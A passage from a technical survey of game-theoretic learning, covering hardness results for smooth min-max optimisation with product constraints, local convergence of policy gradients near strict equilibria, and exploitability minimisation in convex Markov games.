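
### Smooth min-max problems

A two-player zero-sum Markov game is a min-max problem, in which player 1 minimises a smooth function and player 2 maximises it. Several results from 2026 concern finding approximate stationary points of such problems for arbitrary smooth functions f(x,y), where each player chooses a point in its own cube [0,1]ᵈ. At an approximate stationary point, neither player can gain more than ε to first order. If both players minimised f, projected gradient descent would find such a point in O(1/ε²) steps.

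Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (February 2026) that the min-max version is PPAD-hard. An earlier proof by Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis needed constraints linking x to y, and separate policy sets have no such constraints. The new result applies when the accuracy ε is polynomially small in d. The proof's ε contains a factor of 2⁻¹⁴⁰, and hardness at constant accuracy remains open.

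Earlier hardness proofs for Nash equilibria often make one player imitate the other. This fails when the players' objectives are opposed, because if one player gains from being close to the other, the other gains from moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead represent each node of a Pure-Circuit instance by many pairs of variables (xᵢ, yᵢ), and give the node the value 1 if the pairs are far apart overall and 0 if they are close. The gates that use a node as input also disturb its variables, so the proof adds a term Mᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² for each pair, with weights Mᵢ spread over a range wide enough that some of them nearly cancel the disturbance. If a pair with such a weight stays close when it should separate, its position solves a linear variational inequality that is itself PPAD-hard, so any stationary point solves either the Pure-Circuit instance or such an inequality.

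*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) proves a lower bound that doesn't depend on PPAD. Any algorithm that accesses f only through its values and gradients needs a number of queries exponential in some power of d, even when ε is only polynomially small. The proof adds gates to Pure-Circuit that an algorithm can evaluate only by querying an unknown function.

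A weaker hardness result holds with only two variables, one per player. In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) show that every deterministic algorithm needs at least order 1/√ε queries in this setting. They also prove that the problem is hard for CLS, a subclass of PPAD that captures finding stationary points in ordinary minimisation. This CLS-hardness concerns only exponentially small ε, because checking a fine grid solves the two-variable problem in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε.

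None of these results shows that zero-sum Markov games are hard. Gradient domination implies that their stationary points are equilibria, and Shapley's method approximates an equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game, 1/(1−γ) and log(1/ε). A zero-sum Markov game with a moderate horizon therefore can't encode the hard functions unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. The nested and two-timescale gradient methods also have polynomial bounds. The hardness results do show that smoothness and separate policy sets are not enough for a polynomial bound, so a proof has to use further structure such as gradient domination or hidden concavity.

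If γ can be exponentially close to 1, Shapley's method no longer runs in polynomial time. Hansen and Nie note that the exact complexity is then open even for turn-based zero-sum games. Kalavasis and colleagues report that finding approximate Nash equilibria of team zero-sum games is PPAD-complete. The earlier polynomial-time result for team games applies only to games with one adversary.

### Convergence near an equilibrium

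Giannou and colleagues study what happens when players already start near an equilibrium π*. Their main condition is that for some m > 0,

⟨v(π), π − π*⟩ ≤ −m‖π − π*‖² for every profile π near π*.

Giannou and colleagues call such equilibria second-order stationary. If players start close enough to such an equilibrium π*, estimate their gradients from one episode at a time and choose suitable step sizes, their policies converge to π* with high probability. They prove that the squared distance to π* falls as 1/√k over k episodes. The distance therefore falls as k^(−1/4), so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many episodes.

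Their formal definition is stricter than this inequality. It requires the Jacobian of v at π* (the matrix of v's derivatives) to have a negative quadratic form in every permitted direction. In a one-shot game, a player's payoff is linear in its own strategy, so the form is zero in any direction that changes only one player's strategy. No equilibrium of a one-shot game therefore meets the definition, including mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, which does satisfy the inequality above.

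Even the inequality is very restrictive in an ordinary Markov game. Suppose that at π* some player has an alternative action in some state that is exactly as good as its current policy there. By the performance difference lemma, the player's value stays constant as it moves probability to that action. The gradient's component in that direction is then zero throughout, which violates the inequality. The equilibrium must therefore be strict, and so deterministic. Giannou and colleagues say they know of no argument that every second-order stationary equilibrium is strict. The argument above shows this when play reaches every state, which they assume.

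For strict equilibria, Giannou and colleagues prove the much stronger result that, with a modified projection step, the players reach π* exactly after finitely many episodes, despite the noise in their gradient estimates. The reason is simplest to see with exact gradients. Near π*, the gradient entry for each equilibrium action exceeds the entries for the player's other actions in that state by at least some c > 0. A projected step of size η therefore raises the equilibrium action's probability by at least ηc/2, unless it reaches 1 first. This is why the players in the two-state game reach (1,1) exactly.

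Strict equilibria need not exist. Matching pennies has none, and neither does a turn-based game containing the NOT–PURIFY loop described above. Where they exist, they can be poor. If we ignore the irrelevant actions in B, one example is (0,0) in the variant of the two-state game where G can persist after both players choose D. Local convergence is compatible with PPAD-hardness because the players must first find the neighbourhood of an equilibrium.

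### Minimising exploitability

Another approach treats the Nash gap, also called exploitability, as a loss and minimises it over all players' policies together. Computing the gap in a convex Markov game requires solving one convex programme per player, so Gemp and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that is easier to compute and differentiate.

They first add an entropy bonus τH(λᵢ) to each player's utility. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the new utility with respect to the player's occupancy measure λᵢ, with the other players' policies fixed. Let Pgᵢ be the projection of gᵢ onto the directions that preserve the flow constraints. If player i switches to another feasible measure λᵢ′, concavity bounds its gain in the new utility by

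⟨gᵢ, λᵢ′ − λᵢ⟩ = ⟨Pgᵢ, λᵢ′ − λᵢ⟩ ≤ √2·‖Pgᵢ‖,

because two probability distributions are at most √2 apart. The entropy lies between 0 and ln(S·Aᵢ), so the gain in the original utility is at most

τ ln(S·Aᵢ) + √2·‖Pgᵢ‖.

The loss L is the sum of ‖Pgᵢ‖² over all players, and the Nash gap is at most τ ln(S·A_max) + √(2L). Gemp and colleagues give the second term as √(2nL), but the factor √n is unnecessary because no ‖Pgᵢ‖ exceeds √L.

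The bound uses occupancy measures, but the algorithm updates softmax policies. The gradient of L with respect to one player's policy includes that policy's effect on the other players' terms, so computing it requires all players' utilities, and the algorithm is therefore not an independent learning method.

The entropy bonus is needed because L would otherwise be positive at many equilibria. Suppose a single player in a one-state game earns 1 for C and 0 for D. Without the bonus, Pg is (½, −½) at every policy, so the bound on the gap is always 1, even when the player always chooses C, which is the equilibrium. With τ = 0.1, L is zero when the player chooses C with probability 0.99995. At that policy, the bound is 0.069 and the true gap is 0.00005.

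The term τ ln(S·A_max) is the bias that remains when L is zero, and it grows slowly with the size of the game. To keep it below 0.01, τ must be below 0.0072 with two states and two actions, and below 0.00087 with 10,000 states and ten actions. Gemp and colleagues lower τ gradually during the run (annealing).

Annealing doesn't guarantee convergence, because L is not convex in the policies and gradient descent can stop at a point where L is positive and the players are far from equilibrium. Gradient domination doesn't rule this out, because it applies to each player's own utility, not to L. In one-shot games, some annealing methods follow a path of equilibria that starts from uniform play, which is the solution for very large τ. Convex Markov games lack this easy starting point, because maximising the total entropy of the players' occupancy measures is already a non-convex problem. The players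 can detect a failure by computing the true gap at the end.

In experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Gemp and colleagues temporarily reward the players for imitating recorded human play. The final policies deviate only slightly from the human ones and give each player a higher utility, and their exploitability is about 1,000 times lower than that of the human policies. They also report better results than baseline algorithms, including direct minimisation of exploitability through a differentiable convex solver and simultaneous gradient steps with averaged policies. In a robot warehouse, they add a non-smooth safety term to the utilities, and the method finds policies that prioritise safe behaviour over the long run.
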